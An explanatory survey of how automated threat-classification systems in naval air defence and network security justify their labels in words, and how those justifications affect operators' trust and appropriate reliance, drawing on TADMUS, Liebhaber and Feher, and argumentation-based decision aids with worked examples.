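# Natural-language justifications of automated threat classifications: methods and effects on operators' trust

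## What threat classification, justification and calibrated trust mean

Armed forces and network security teams use automated systems to classify ships, aircraft, buildings and network traffic as, for example, friendly or hostile, benign or malicious. Some of these systems also display a natural-language justification, which is a sentence or two giving reasons for the label. Programs that give their reasons in English date back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. The standard example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. Designers add justifications to threat displays mostly because they hope that people who can read the reasons will judge better whether to accept the label.

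In an invented example, a radar track turns toward an airbase, and the display labels it "hostile" with the justification "descending at high speed, heading directly for the base, no reply to identification challenge". The operator, the person who must accept, reject or act on the label, has perhaps a minute. Accepting a wrong label could lead to the shooting down of an airliner, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988, while rejecting a correct one could let a bomber destroy the base.

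Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, describe the same choice in a parole hearing, where an examiner must accept or override a program's recommendation. Their military example is a Patriot missile battery whose operators trusted the system's proposed course of action and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. They also explain why a good test record does not show whether a particular recommendation is right. A system that scored 99 per cent in testing is wrong once in a hundred cases, and the operator cannot tell from the score whether this is that case, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. The operator needs information about this track, and a justification is one way to supply it.

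### From observed cues to a label

A threat classification assigns an object or event to a category. It rests on a threat assessment, which is a judgment about whether someone is in a position to do harm and intends to. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) follows Little and Rogova in defining threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. If this is read as multiplication, the threat is zero whenever any factor is zero. An allied fighter pilot over the base is therefore not a threat, having capability and opportunity but no intent. Neither is a hostile pilot who is far out of range with no weapons left, and so has only intent.

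Steinberg also places threat assessment within data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one assessment. The first level of his scheme covers recognising objects, the second covers working out how they relate to one another, and the third covers threat assessment. A system can therefore identify an aircraft correctly and still be wrong about the threat.

No sensor measures intent, so it has to be inferred from other measurements. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) lists heading, altitude and speed as cues to intent, and target type, weapon type, speed and direction as cues to capability. Some of the same measurements are therefore used to judge both.

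*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) shows clearly how such cues become a label. The simplest level of the system it describes only raises a flag, for example when an aircraft enters a prohibited zone or its speed strays too far from its own average. The next level produces a number between 0 and 1. One formula compares the aircraft's heading with the direction of the defended site. The value is 1 when the two coincide, shrinks as the aircraft turns aside, and is 0 when it flies away. The system computes a value for every pair of aircraft and site, multiplies each by the site's priority, and adds the results for each aircraft. An aircraft that scores 0.9 against a site with priority 0.7, and 0.2 against another with priority 0.3, gets 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The operator sees the aircraft ranked by these totals and may override them.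 A third level estimates the probability of an attack or a kill, but it requires knowledge of the enemy's weapons and doctrine, which Roux and van Vuuren say is very hard to get.

Other designers write rules. The system in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) labels a target "High" if it is close, fast, low, very lethal, flying at a high angle of attack and on a strike or interdiction mission. It labels the opposite extreme "Low" and interpolates between the two. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) derives a threat value from the probability distribution of the movement data alone, and the operator weighs that value and the available weapons before deciding whether to attack. Network intrusion detectors mostly learn from past traffic, and many are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several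 models.

The direction formula gives an airliner whose route crosses the base the same value as a bomber on the same line. The arithmetic is correct for both aircraft, and so is the phrase "heading directly for the base". The error lies in inferring intent from movement, and a justification that only repeats the movement data does not expose it.

### Faithful explanation and persuasive justification

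Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations from justifications, which ordinary speech conflates. An explanation describes how a system reached a decision, while a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. For threat displays, it is convenient to use "justification" more broadly, for any text that gives the operator reasons for a classification, whether or not those reasons produced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reports what determined the classifier's output. A fully faithful justification is also an explanation in Tajouri and colleagues' sense. An unfaithful one may be fluent, relevant and even true of the object, but give reasons that played no part in the classification.

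The difference between explaining a classification and justifying it matters most when the classifier is wrong. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an analyst whose image classifier identifies an enemy vehicle. The explanation shows that the classifier relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several patterns on all its vehicle types, and so infers that the label may be wrong. Suppose the display had instead offered a sentence about the vehicle's turret and tracks, which an expert would expect to see cited. Even if that sentence were true, the analyst would have had more convincing reasons to accept the label and would have lost the only clue that it was unsound.

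Faithfulness alone is not enough. In the second half of the same scenario, another vehicle carries a camouflage pattern that was absent from the training data. The classifier still labels it, but the input is so unlike the training data that an explanation of the label may be meaningless. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the operator also needs an estimate of the system's uncertainty, in particular the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

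A faithful justification is easier to write for some classifiers than for others. If a written rule produced the label, a program can print that rule. A model with thousands of learned parameters has no such rule, so designers often use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Text based on these numbers can be wrong because the numbers misrepresent what the model did or because the text misrepresents the numbers. An engineer can roughly check the text by changing the input it cites and running the classifier again. If the text cites altitude but the label stays the same at every altitude, the text is suspect, though not refuted, since another input may have been enough on its own to produce the label.

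### How a system writes a justification

Natural language generation means producing text from data or a model's internal values. It involves choosing the content, ordering it and wording it, and each step can change what the operator concludes.

Choosing comes first because a system always holds more than it can show. Cancro and colleagues sort the candidates into seven kinds:

- similar past cases
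- the change in an input that would alter the output
- the influence of each input
- the system's confidence
- its past performance
- its uncertainty
- the logic behind the result

For the radar track, the program might cite the descent, the heading and the missing reply but leave out that the aircraft is inside a civil air corridor. Each cited fact is accurate, but the omission alone makes the operator more likely to judge the aircraft hostile.

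Next, the program orders the items and relates them to each other. "It is in an air corridor, but it has not replied" and "it has not replied, but it is in an air corridor" contain the same two facts but leave different impressions. Finally, the program puts the items into words, turning a speed into "high speed" and a score of 0.69 into "probably hostile". Somebody has to decide which scores count as "probably", and an operator who reads that word cannot recover the 0.69.

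A template is a fixed sentence with slots that the program fills from its data. The same data always produce the same words, and the sentence can contain only reasons that a designer provided for. A language model generates a new sentence each time, so it can handle combinations of evidence that nobody foresaw, but the sentence can also include a reason that is not in the data.

There is some evidence that generated justifications can work as intended. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) reports that justifications written by natural language generation helped people decide correctly whether a prediction was accurate. This is a stronger result than finding that people liked the text or agreed with the system more often.

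### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) follow the automation researchers Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. Either can occur without the other. For example, a client may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it is the best on offer, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular proposal.

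Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Cancro and colleagues trace the idea to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that supervisors must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. Appropriate reliance is the corresponding behaviour of following the system's advice in cases where it is right and overriding it in cases where it is wrong.

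Under these definitions, a rise in trust may be good or bad. If a detector is right six times in ten and its operators treat it as nearly infallible, a more convincing justification makes their overtrust worse. Trust is easy to measure with a questionnaire, and the answers do predict some behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on the system also agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). Reported reliance tended to be higher among participants who used the system's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. These results do not show whether the extra agreement was with correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, likewise concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal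 whether people rely on a system appropriately.

A justification can help an operator reject a wrong label only if the error leaves some trace in the text. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn to spot, from random ones, which do not. If all the errors are random, reading the justifications will not help the operator tell good advice from bad, and the best policy is to follow either the person or the system, whichever is more accurate on average.

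### Two fractions and a worked example

To measure appropriate reliance, an experimenter needs to know what the operator would have decided alone. The operator therefore judges first, then sees the system's label, then makes a final decision. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the first judgment and the label differ, because agreement gives no sign of who relied on whom. They compute two fractions, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the names relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

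RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgment and correct advice

RSR = correct first judgments kept ÷ all cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice

Both range from 0 to 1, and an ideal operator scores 1 on each. A low RSR indicates over-reliance, in which a person abandons an initially correct answer.

Suppose that a system labels 100 alerts as threat or benign and is right on 80 of them. An operator works through all 100 with these results:

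| System's label | Operator's first judgment | Alerts | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 79 |

RAIR is 16/20, or 0.80, and RSR is 3/12, or 0.25. Working alone, the operator was right on 60 + 12 = 72 alerts. With the system, the operator was right on 79, which is seven more than alone but one fewer than the 80 that accepting every label would have achieved.

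When the operator and the system disagreed, the operator deferred to the system 80 per cent of the time if it was right and 75 per cent of the time if it was wrong, and so barely distinguished between the two cases. Agreement with the system rose from 68 alerts to 93, which would have looked like a clear success in a study that measured only agreement.

A second operator starts from the same first judgments but switches on only 10 of the 20 and keeps 9 of the 12. The final score is again 79, but RAIR is now 0.50 and RSR 0.75. Accuracy alone doesn't show that this operator is stubborn and the first compliant. They also need different remedies. The first operator would beat the system, with a total of 81, by keeping 5 of the 12 correct judgments instead of 3.

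Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the pair outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. The pair that scored 79 fails by that standard, because it beat the person's 72 but not the system's 80. Guo et al. (2024) object to the conventional definition of appropriate reliance as a yes-or-no measure, and the example supports their objection, since a pair that scored 50 would fail just as a pair that scored 79 does. They also point out that wrong reliance has several possible causes. A person may misjudge how likely the system is to be right, or may judge that correctly but weigh the outcomes differently from the experimenter. The second possibility is a serious one in air defence. An operator who overrides many "benign" labels because a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm will look inaccurate in the table but may be acting sensibly.

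Experiments outside the military give early evidence of how explanations affect RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and half of them were shown highlights of the words that had influenced the classifier. RAIR rose from about 30 to 39 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance, while RSR (72 against 69 per cent) and trust hardly changed. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed the gain in reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting correct advice than feature-based explanations did (higher RAIR), but worse at resisting wrong advice than no explanation did (lower RSR).

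*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations, the closest match to a written justification. The explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. Explanations that simply made people more likely to agree would produce much the same pattern wherever the advice is right more often than wrong.

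It is doubtful how far such results apply to operators at a radar console. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, many of them crowd workers, and most of the tasks came from education, business or leisure.

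## The US Navy's display of evidence for and against a threat

In the 1990s the US Navy built a threat display and tested it on experienced officers of the kind who would use it. The work was part of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which the Navy began after two opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the commander of the frigate USS Stark judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat and held his fire, and the aircraft's missiles killed members of his crew. In 1988 the commander of USS Vincennes mistook an approaching airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a threat and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

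Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) report in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that the Vincennes team had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. The consoles showed only the current altitude, as a number, so operators had to remember the previous number and compare the two to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Hutchins and colleagues blame the missing record for part of the error. They also cite the Navy's official investigation, which listed stress, fixation on the task and "an unconscious distortion of data" as possible causes. The TADMUS researchers tried to design for both problems. A better display can supply the missing record, but it is less clear that it can correct officers who see what they expect to see.

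The researchers first measured how experienced officers performed with the Navy's existing displays. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer (the commander's deputy for fighting the ship), worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario contained 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that deserved attention, among many that did not. On average, the pairs did only half of what their rules of engagement required. They made an average of 14 errors that could have led to deaths or serious political embarrassment, with a range of nine to 22.

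Most of these errors were omissions, such as failing to prepare a defence when an aircraft came within missile range. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) also reports that officers confused similar track numbers, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and stuck to their first judgment of a track after new information came in.

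### Recognising a pattern and building a story

Experienced officers mostly recognise a situation instead of analysing it. An officer who has seen hundreds of aircraft fly along an airline route at 25,000 feet knows from memory what the next one will probably do and how to respond. Psychologists call this feature matching, or recognition-primed decision making. It is fast, and it works as long as the new case resembles the remembered ones.

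The display works less well when the data conflict. Hutchins and colleagues take altitude as an example. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a potential threat, but many aircraft, both harmless and threatening, fly in between. Speed is also ambiguous, since a low aircraft that slows down may be collecting better targeting information or may have an innocent reason.

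People make sense of evidence of this sort by building a causal story that accounts for it, a process called explanation-based reasoning or story generation. The idea comes from the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors arrange the testimony into a narrative of causes and intentions and then choose the verdict that matches it. Which story a juror accepts, and how confidently, depends on how much of the evidence it covers, how coherent it is, whether there is a serious alternative, and how well it fits one of the available verdicts.

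A naval officer classifies an aircraft as a "threat" or "non-threat", and some facts will contradict either verdict. The officer reconciles these facts with assumptions, for example that an attacker is sending a false civil identification signal, or that an airliner's pilot missed the radio warnings. With enough assumptions, almost any fact can fit almost any story, so an early judgment can survive contrary evidence. The TADMUS designers therefore put the assumptions on the screen.

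Analysts identified 103 judgments that officers had made about what was going on in 14 real incidents. The officers had reached about 87 per cent of them by recognition and the other 13 per cent by story generation. But ambiguous cases are overrepresented in that 13 per cent, and a justification can help most in those cases.

### What the officer sees

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) describes a system of six modules on one screen. Suppose an officer selects track 7041, an invented aircraft 35 nautical miles away. It is flying toward the ship at 250 knots and has descended from 16,000 to 11,000 feet in two minutes. It is transmitting a civil identification signal, but its pilot has not answered two radio warnings.

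The **track summary** lists the aircraft's bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, and the system's classification, in this example "threat". The **track history** plots the aircraft's movements on a graph. The descent appears as a falling line, so operators don't have to remember the earlier altitude reading of 16,000. The graph also shows the estimated worst-case distance from which the aircraft could release its weapons, and the reach of the ship's own weapons.

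The **response manager** is meant to keep operators from forgetting actions. It draws a bar for each action that the ship's orders require, such as issuing a warning or jamming the aircraft's radar. Each bar runs from the earliest to the latest range at which the action would be effective, and a moving pointer marks the current range of track 7041. Colours distinguish the actions already taken from those still to come.

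The **comparison to normal values** supports recognition with a coloured square for each of eight measurements. The colour shows whether the value fits the typical profile of a threat or non-threat, does not fit it, or is unknown. When the officer places the cursor on the square for electronic emissions, a short line gives the radar, the type of aircraft that carries it and the missile to expect.

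The **track priority list** has alerts and ranks all the tracks that need attention, so that an officer focused on track 7041 does not overlook the others.

The remaining module, the **basis for assessment**, gives the reasons for the classification. It lists the evidence for a hypothesis, the evidence against it and the assumptions that the officer must make to accept it. The officer can examine the alternative hypothesis in the same way. For track 7041 the entries might be these:

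| | Hypothesis: threat | Hypothesis: non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Flying toward the ship; descending; no reply to two warnings | Civil identification signal; close to an airline route; no military radar detected |
| Evidence against | Civil identification signal; close to an airline route; no military radar detected | Flying toward the ship; descending; no reply to two warnings |
| Assumptions | The aircraft carries a weapon; its identification signal is false | The pilot cannot receive the warnings; the aircraft is descending to land |

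The two columns contain the same six observations and differ only in their assumptions. An officer who had recognised an attack from the descent and the silence now has to consider whether the identification signal is false. The officer can also use the assumptions to decide what to check. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, a commander can call the track a threat only by assuming that it carries a weapon, so the commander sends a friendly aircraft to look.

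The module sorts short entries of evidence under fixed headings rather than generating prose, and it leaves the officer to connect them. An argument-generating decision aid would supply the connections too. The module's list is still a justification, and it is faithful in one respect, because its entries are the data from which the system computed its threat assessment. But the list does not show how much each item counted, so the officer cannot tell whether the descent settled the classification of track 7041 or hardly affected it.

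The designers stopped short of a recommendation because an officer who receives only the command "engage" and wants to check it must work backward to the facts that might warrant it. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which tells users what to do without giving reasons, from a status display, which describes the situation and so includes the reasons. They class all six modules as status displays, although the response manager is also partly a command display. Officers who tried earlier versions had wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage, and the system provides those data on request.

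### What happened in the simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested the system with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a ship's defence. Each team ran two scenarios with the existing displays alone and two with the new system added, and the experimenters varied the order. All the scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft, little time and many tracks of unclear intent. Before the test, the teams trained on both arrangements and completed two practice scenarios.

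At set times, the experimenters asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks with the new system early and midway through the scenario. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the critical tracks had become obvious by then. With the new system, they were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

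The system made no difference to how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated with radar. Either action can provoke a pilot who means no harm. Morrison and colleagues suggest that commanders who understood the situation clearly may have felt able to hold off. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the system had no effect on these decisions.

The teams also talked less, mainly because they exchanged less sensor data by voice. Questions about an aircraft's speed, altitude or electronic emissions made up a smaller share of their requests for clarification. The share of questions about its position on the map did not fall, and the version of the display under test had no link to the map. The smaller share of questions about information the display supplied is good evidence that the officers read the display and relied on it.

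There is much less evidence about the list of reasons. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so none of the measured gains can be credited to the basis for assessment. Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the system. The officers were doing so in 66 per cent of the checks, but they looked mostly at the system's upper half, which held the track summary, the track history and the response manager.

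The officers rated the whole system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average. They found the mainly textual modules harder to use than the ones designed for a quick look. They said the basis for assessment helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to study it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. These are expert opinions about what the list would prevent, and Morrison and colleagues do not report how often the teams attacked the wrong aircraft with and without it.

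The experimenters also did not compare cases in which the system's classification was right with cases in which it was wrong. They did not report how often the teams took defensive action against harmless aircraft, which would have shown whether the teams were simply quicker to act against every aircraft. The experiment therefore did not measure trust calibration. However, the officers did not want to be bound by the system's classifications, since they often asked for a way to override its threat assessments and priorities.

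Eight teams is a small sample, and they did not use the final version of the display. The designers later added a map to the screen and removed the comparison to normal values, which the officers had disliked and not used as intended. Morrison and colleagues also credit the system with raising the commanders' confidence and lowering their workload, but they report no measurements of either.

### How Navy officers rate an aircraft

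Another weakness of the list of reasons was the algorithm behind it, which rated and ranked the tracks. Liebhaber and Feher (2002) report in *Air Threat Assessment* that experienced Navy personnel considered this algorithm too simple. An accurate list of the inputs is of little use to an officer if the calculation is poor. The Navy's researchers therefore studied how people with air-defence experience at sea rate an aircraft, and built a new algorithm from the results.

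They identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between six and 13. A cue received a high weight if participants used it often and consulted it early. Six stood out, in this order of importance:

1. where the aircraft came from
2. its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. distance from an airline route
6. the type of radar it was using

Speed, course, range and visible weapons were among the less important cues.

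Participants first formed an idea of what kind of aircraft it was, such as an airliner or a military jet. Each kind had what Liebhaber and Feher call a template: a set of relevant cues, a range of expected values for each, and a baseline threat rating. Participants then compared the aircraft with the template instead of simply adding up the evidence. The better it fitted, the lower they rated the threat. The number of cues they examined did not affect the rating, but a single unexpected value in one of the six main cues was likely to change it. Altitude is one of the six, so the false reports of a descent could have done much harm aboard the Vincennes.

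The model always checks the six main cues first and stops if all their values are as expected. An unexpected value lowers the fit by the weight of that cue, and the model then checks the other cues in the template. Each further value raises the fit if it is within the expected range and lowers it if it is not. The model continues until the fit is back at 100 per cent or no cues are left. As it checks each value, it also moves the threat rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, up or down from the baseline according to how threatening the value is.

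Suppose that the officer judges track 7041 to be an airliner, which has a baseline threat rating of 2 (an invented figure). Five of the main cues match the airliner template, but the aircraft is at 11,000 feet and the template's minimum is 20,000. If this mismatch adds 1 point (also invented), the rating rises to 3. Because of the mismatch, the model also includes speed. For an aircraft near a coast, Liebhaber and Feher give an increase of 0.2 for 250 knots and 1.8 for 500 knots. Leaving the remaining cues aside, track 7041 would score 3.2 at 250 knots and 4.8 at 500 knots.

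In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, participants offered an explanation to reconcile the data with the template. For track 7041, they might say that the airliner was coming in to land. The researchers found no sign that anyone switched to a different template when the data conflicted with the first. The officers in the earlier simulations likewise kept their first assessment despite new information.

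The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants, so the two sets of ratings shared about half their variance. The reported p-value of 0.022 implies that the correlation was based on only about ten pairs of ratings. Liebhaber and Feher also found that the algorithm's ratings stayed within the range of disagreement among the experts and were higher for enemy aircraft than for friendly ones. But agreement with officers doesn't show that the ratings were correct. If an officer starts from the wrong template, an algorithm that uses the same template and weighs the cues the same way offers little independent check.

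### From the model to a better display

Liebhaber and Feher drew seven guidelines from this research, from earlier evaluations of the TADMUS system and from discussions with air-defence officers. When the officer selects a track, a window should open, preferably close to the aircraft's symbol on the map. It should show the threat rating, its history and a full list of cues with their values. The list should run from the most to the least important cue, with bars showing the effect of each. A separate list should rank all the tracks by threat.

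The guidelines also require faithfulness, meaning that the cues on the screen must be the same ones that the algorithm uses. The bars in the proposed window take this further than the plain list of evidence did by showing feature attributions. A bar to the left of a value shows how much that value raises the threat rating, and a bar to the right shows how much it lowers it. Track 7041 would have a long bar on the left for altitude and a short one for speed, with bars on the right for its identification signal and the nearby airline route.

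Liebhaber and Feher are not consistent about what the bars measure, however. Their guideline defines a bar as the difference between the observed and expected values, but their description of the window defines it as the effect on the threat rating. A very unusual value of a minor cue would get a long bar under the first definition and a short one under the second. The officer can see from the bars what determined the rating only if they follow the second definition.

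Officers can read the list of cues faster if it follows the order in which they already consider them, but they may then stop after the first few, as they already tend to do. Liebhaber and Feher hoped that the bars would counteract this habit by showing when an early cue had little effect.

They also recommended words over numbers for the rating, because the officers they consulted regarded threat as a fuzzy judgment that a number would make look too exact. The window therefore labels a track High, Medium or Low, although the graph of past ratings keeps all seven levels. The same officers preferred the bars to panels of only text and numbers. Together with the low usability ratings for the textual modules in the simulator, this suggests that people who have to decide within minutes may not want to read justifications at all.

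Liebhaber and Feher only proposed the window. They expected it to reduce both missed threats and false alarms, but they report no experiment in which officers used it to accept or reject a rating. Feher, Morrison and others later tested a different use for such ratings in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2004). An algorithm rated the aircraft on a crowded display and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones, while 27 Navy participants watched for threats and responded to them. Dimming directs an officer's attention without giving a reason, so if the algorithm wrongly rates an attacker as harmless, the dimming gives the officer no evidence with which to question the rating.

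## Decision aids that argue for their threat rankings

A program can explain a threat ranking most easily if its designers wrote down the threat model as rules, weights or a network of relationships. *Alerting, Explanation, and Knowledge Acquisition for a Naval Threat Assessment Expert System* (Gadbois, 1988) describes an early example from the US Navy. A watch officer sets an alert by listing conditions, such as that two craft of the same category are within range to intercept and will come within 200 nautical miles. When the tracks in the database meet all the conditions, the program issues a warning. Its explanation pairs each condition with the data that satisfied it, so the officer can confirm the warning or find the bad data behind it.

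Gadbois also describes a choice that designers of such explanations face. The text can retrace the program's own steps, which then have to make sense to the user, or it can present separate reasoning that leads to the same conclusion. Separate reasoning stays readable however abstract the calculation is, but it may not reflect how the program reached its conclusion.

### Why the most threatening target may not come first

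In *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control* (2006), Irandoust and Benaskeur of Defence R&D Canada designed a module that defends a recommendation against the operator's objections. The recommendation covers which targets a warship should engage and in what order.

The system produces two lists, one ranking the targets by threat and the other by order of engagement. The lists can differ because an intermediate step, the engageability assessment, determines what the ship can do about each target. It checks the rules of engagement, the ammunition, the range, the suitability of the weapon and the radars' blind zones (sectors that a radar cannot cover). It then gives each target a score that rises with the number of options the ship has against it, where 0 means no options.

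For a sequence of two targets, the system multiplies the first target's present score by the score the second will have when the first engagement ends. Suppose missile A is more threatening than missile B, and their present scores are 4 and 3 (invented figures). While the ship engages A, B will enter the blind zone of the fire-control radar, which guides the ship's own missiles. B's score will then be 0, so this sequence scores 4 × 0 = 0. If the ship engages B first, A will still be within the radar's coverage afterwards and will score 2. That sequence scores 3 × 2 = 6, so the system recommends engaging B first.

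That will look wrong to many officers. According to Irandoust and Benaskeur, modern navies commonly set priorities from the threat list and consider the limits of their weapons only later. An operator who expected A first and is accountable for the decision may discard the advice.

### An objection and its answer

Irandoust and Benaskeur first tried to write the justification in the form proposed by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The data are the two missiles and their scores, and the claim is that the ship should engage B first. The warrant, which justifies the step from data to claim, is that B is about to enter the blind zone. The backing, which supports the warrant, is that the ship needs surface-to-air missiles against these targets and those missiles need the radar. The rebuttal, or exception, is that the ship is much less likely to destroy B than A.

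They found this form inadequate for an operator in a hurry. The backing is of little use to someone who wants to know which factors the system considered. An operator may also accept that the blind zone is a problem but object that the ship could turn. They therefore added a sequence of argument, objection and response.

The sequence depends on dividing the constraints into those the ship cannot relax, such as the rules of engagement or a lack of ammunition, and those it may be able to relax. The designers list a remedy for each of the latter. For example, someone can reassign a busy radar, and the ship can wait or move if the target is in a blind zone. The remedies also serve as the module's list of expected objections.

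In the main worked example, the system recommends not engaging A at all. With the details filled in from the rest of the design, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The threat evaluation ranks A above B, but the engageability assessment gives A a score of 0.
2. The system stores the constraints that engaging A would violate. None of them is of the fixed kind.
3. Before the operator objects, the module displays two arguments. A is in the blind zone of the only available fire-control radar, and the other such radar is assigned to another target.
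4. The operator objects that the ship could wait until A leaves the blind zone.
5. The module responds that A will have left the weapon's range as well.
6. The operator objects that the ship could move to clear the blind zone.
7. The module responds with a reason why it cannot, for example that moving would jeopardise engagements in progress or put more threatening objects in a blind zone.

If the rules of engagement had forbidden an attack on A, the module would have displayed only that argument, leaving out the relaxable constraints. Irandoust and Benaskeur ruled out a genuine dialogue because there is no time for it, so the module prepares its responses in advance. They report no test with operators, and the system was still being designed for the Canadian Navy.

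### When the system is wrong

A module like this could persuade an operator to drop a correct objection. Irandoust and Benaskeur write that the system has to "convince" the operator that its reasoning is sound, and they assume an operator who is under stress, lacks confidence and rejects good advice. They do not discuss operators who give in to bad advice. The design is meant to raise RAIR, but nobody has measured its effect on RSR.

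Their paper does offer material for a reply. A program can check more constraints than a person can keep in mind, so when the two disagree, the operator may well have overlooked something. The arguments are also faithful, because they come from constraints the system actually checked, and this exposes some errors. For example, if the database still lists the second radar as busy when it has just finished its engagement, an officer who reads this in the argument can correct the mistake.

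This reply fails when the mistake is about the target. The objections in the worked example all concern the ship's own position and resources, because the engageability assessment takes the threat ranking as given. If A is an airliner the system has wrongly ranked as the greatest threat, the module can produce arguments about radars and ranges but none about whether A is hostile. Irandoust and Benaskeur were extending their analysis to threat evaluation, but they don't present the result.

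The treatment of fixed constraints is also too confident in holding that the user cannot object to an argument from the rules of engagement. Whether the rules permit an attack usually depends on what the target is, so an officer who thinks the system has misidentified it has a good objection.

The paper also gives no example of an objection that succeeds. The module's database holds the constraints that the operator's preferred plan would violate, but no facts that support the plan. A program could instead help to develop both sides of the argument, much as the US Navy's evidence display listed both. *Belief-based hybrid argumentation for threat assessment* (2015) describes an assistant that considers arguments for and against several competing stories about what might happen. It assigns a degree of belief to each argument, combines them and selects the most probable story.

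### Explaining a ranking by its criteria

At the same Canadian laboratory, Bélanger and Martel (2006) worked on rankings of military plans in *Explanations for a Decision Support System Based on MCDA* (multicriterion decision aid). In one application, officers compared plans for responding to drug smugglers' aircraft on 14 criteria, such as flexibility, cost and the risk of losing personnel. The same method could rank threats, with aircraft in place of plans and cues in place of criteria.

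Bélanger and Martel illustrate the method with three plans and three unnamed criteria, on which higher values are better:

| | Weight | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Criterion 2 | 0.13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Criterion 3 | 0.54 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The program ranks plan 3 first, plan 2 second and plan 1 last. If the user asks why plan 3 is ahead of plan 2, the program fills in a template. It reports one piece of evidence for plan 3 (criterion 3) and two for plan 2 (criteria 1 and 2). It then states that plan 3 is preferred because criterion 3 has a weight of 0.54, while criteria 1 and 2 have a combined weight of 0.46.

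The sentence is easy to follow, but it does not describe how the program reached its ranking. The method penalises a plan that falls far behind on any one criterion. Plan 3 trails plan 2 by 2 points on criterion 1, close to the 2.5 at which the method would veto it. The penalty cuts plan 3's support from 0.54 to 0.38. Plan 2 incurs no penalty and keeps its 0.46, so it is slightly ahead in a direct comparison.

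Plan 3 comes first only because of plan 1. For each plan, the program adds up its support against all the others and subtracts their support against it:

Plan 3: (0.87 + 0.38) − (0.13 + 0.46) = 0.66

Plan 2: (0.33 + 0.46) − (0.00 + 0.38) = 0.41

The first figure in each bracket comes from the comparison with plan 1, which plan 3 beats by much more than plan 2 does. If the staff dropped plan 1 from the list, plan 2 would move into first place. If asked to explain the new ranking, the program would print that there is no simple justification, because none of its templates would apply.

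The template for a veto is more accurate. To explain why plan 2 is ahead of plan 1, the program reports that plan 2's lead on criterion 1 exceeds the veto threshold, which is what reduced plan 1's support against plan 2 to zero.

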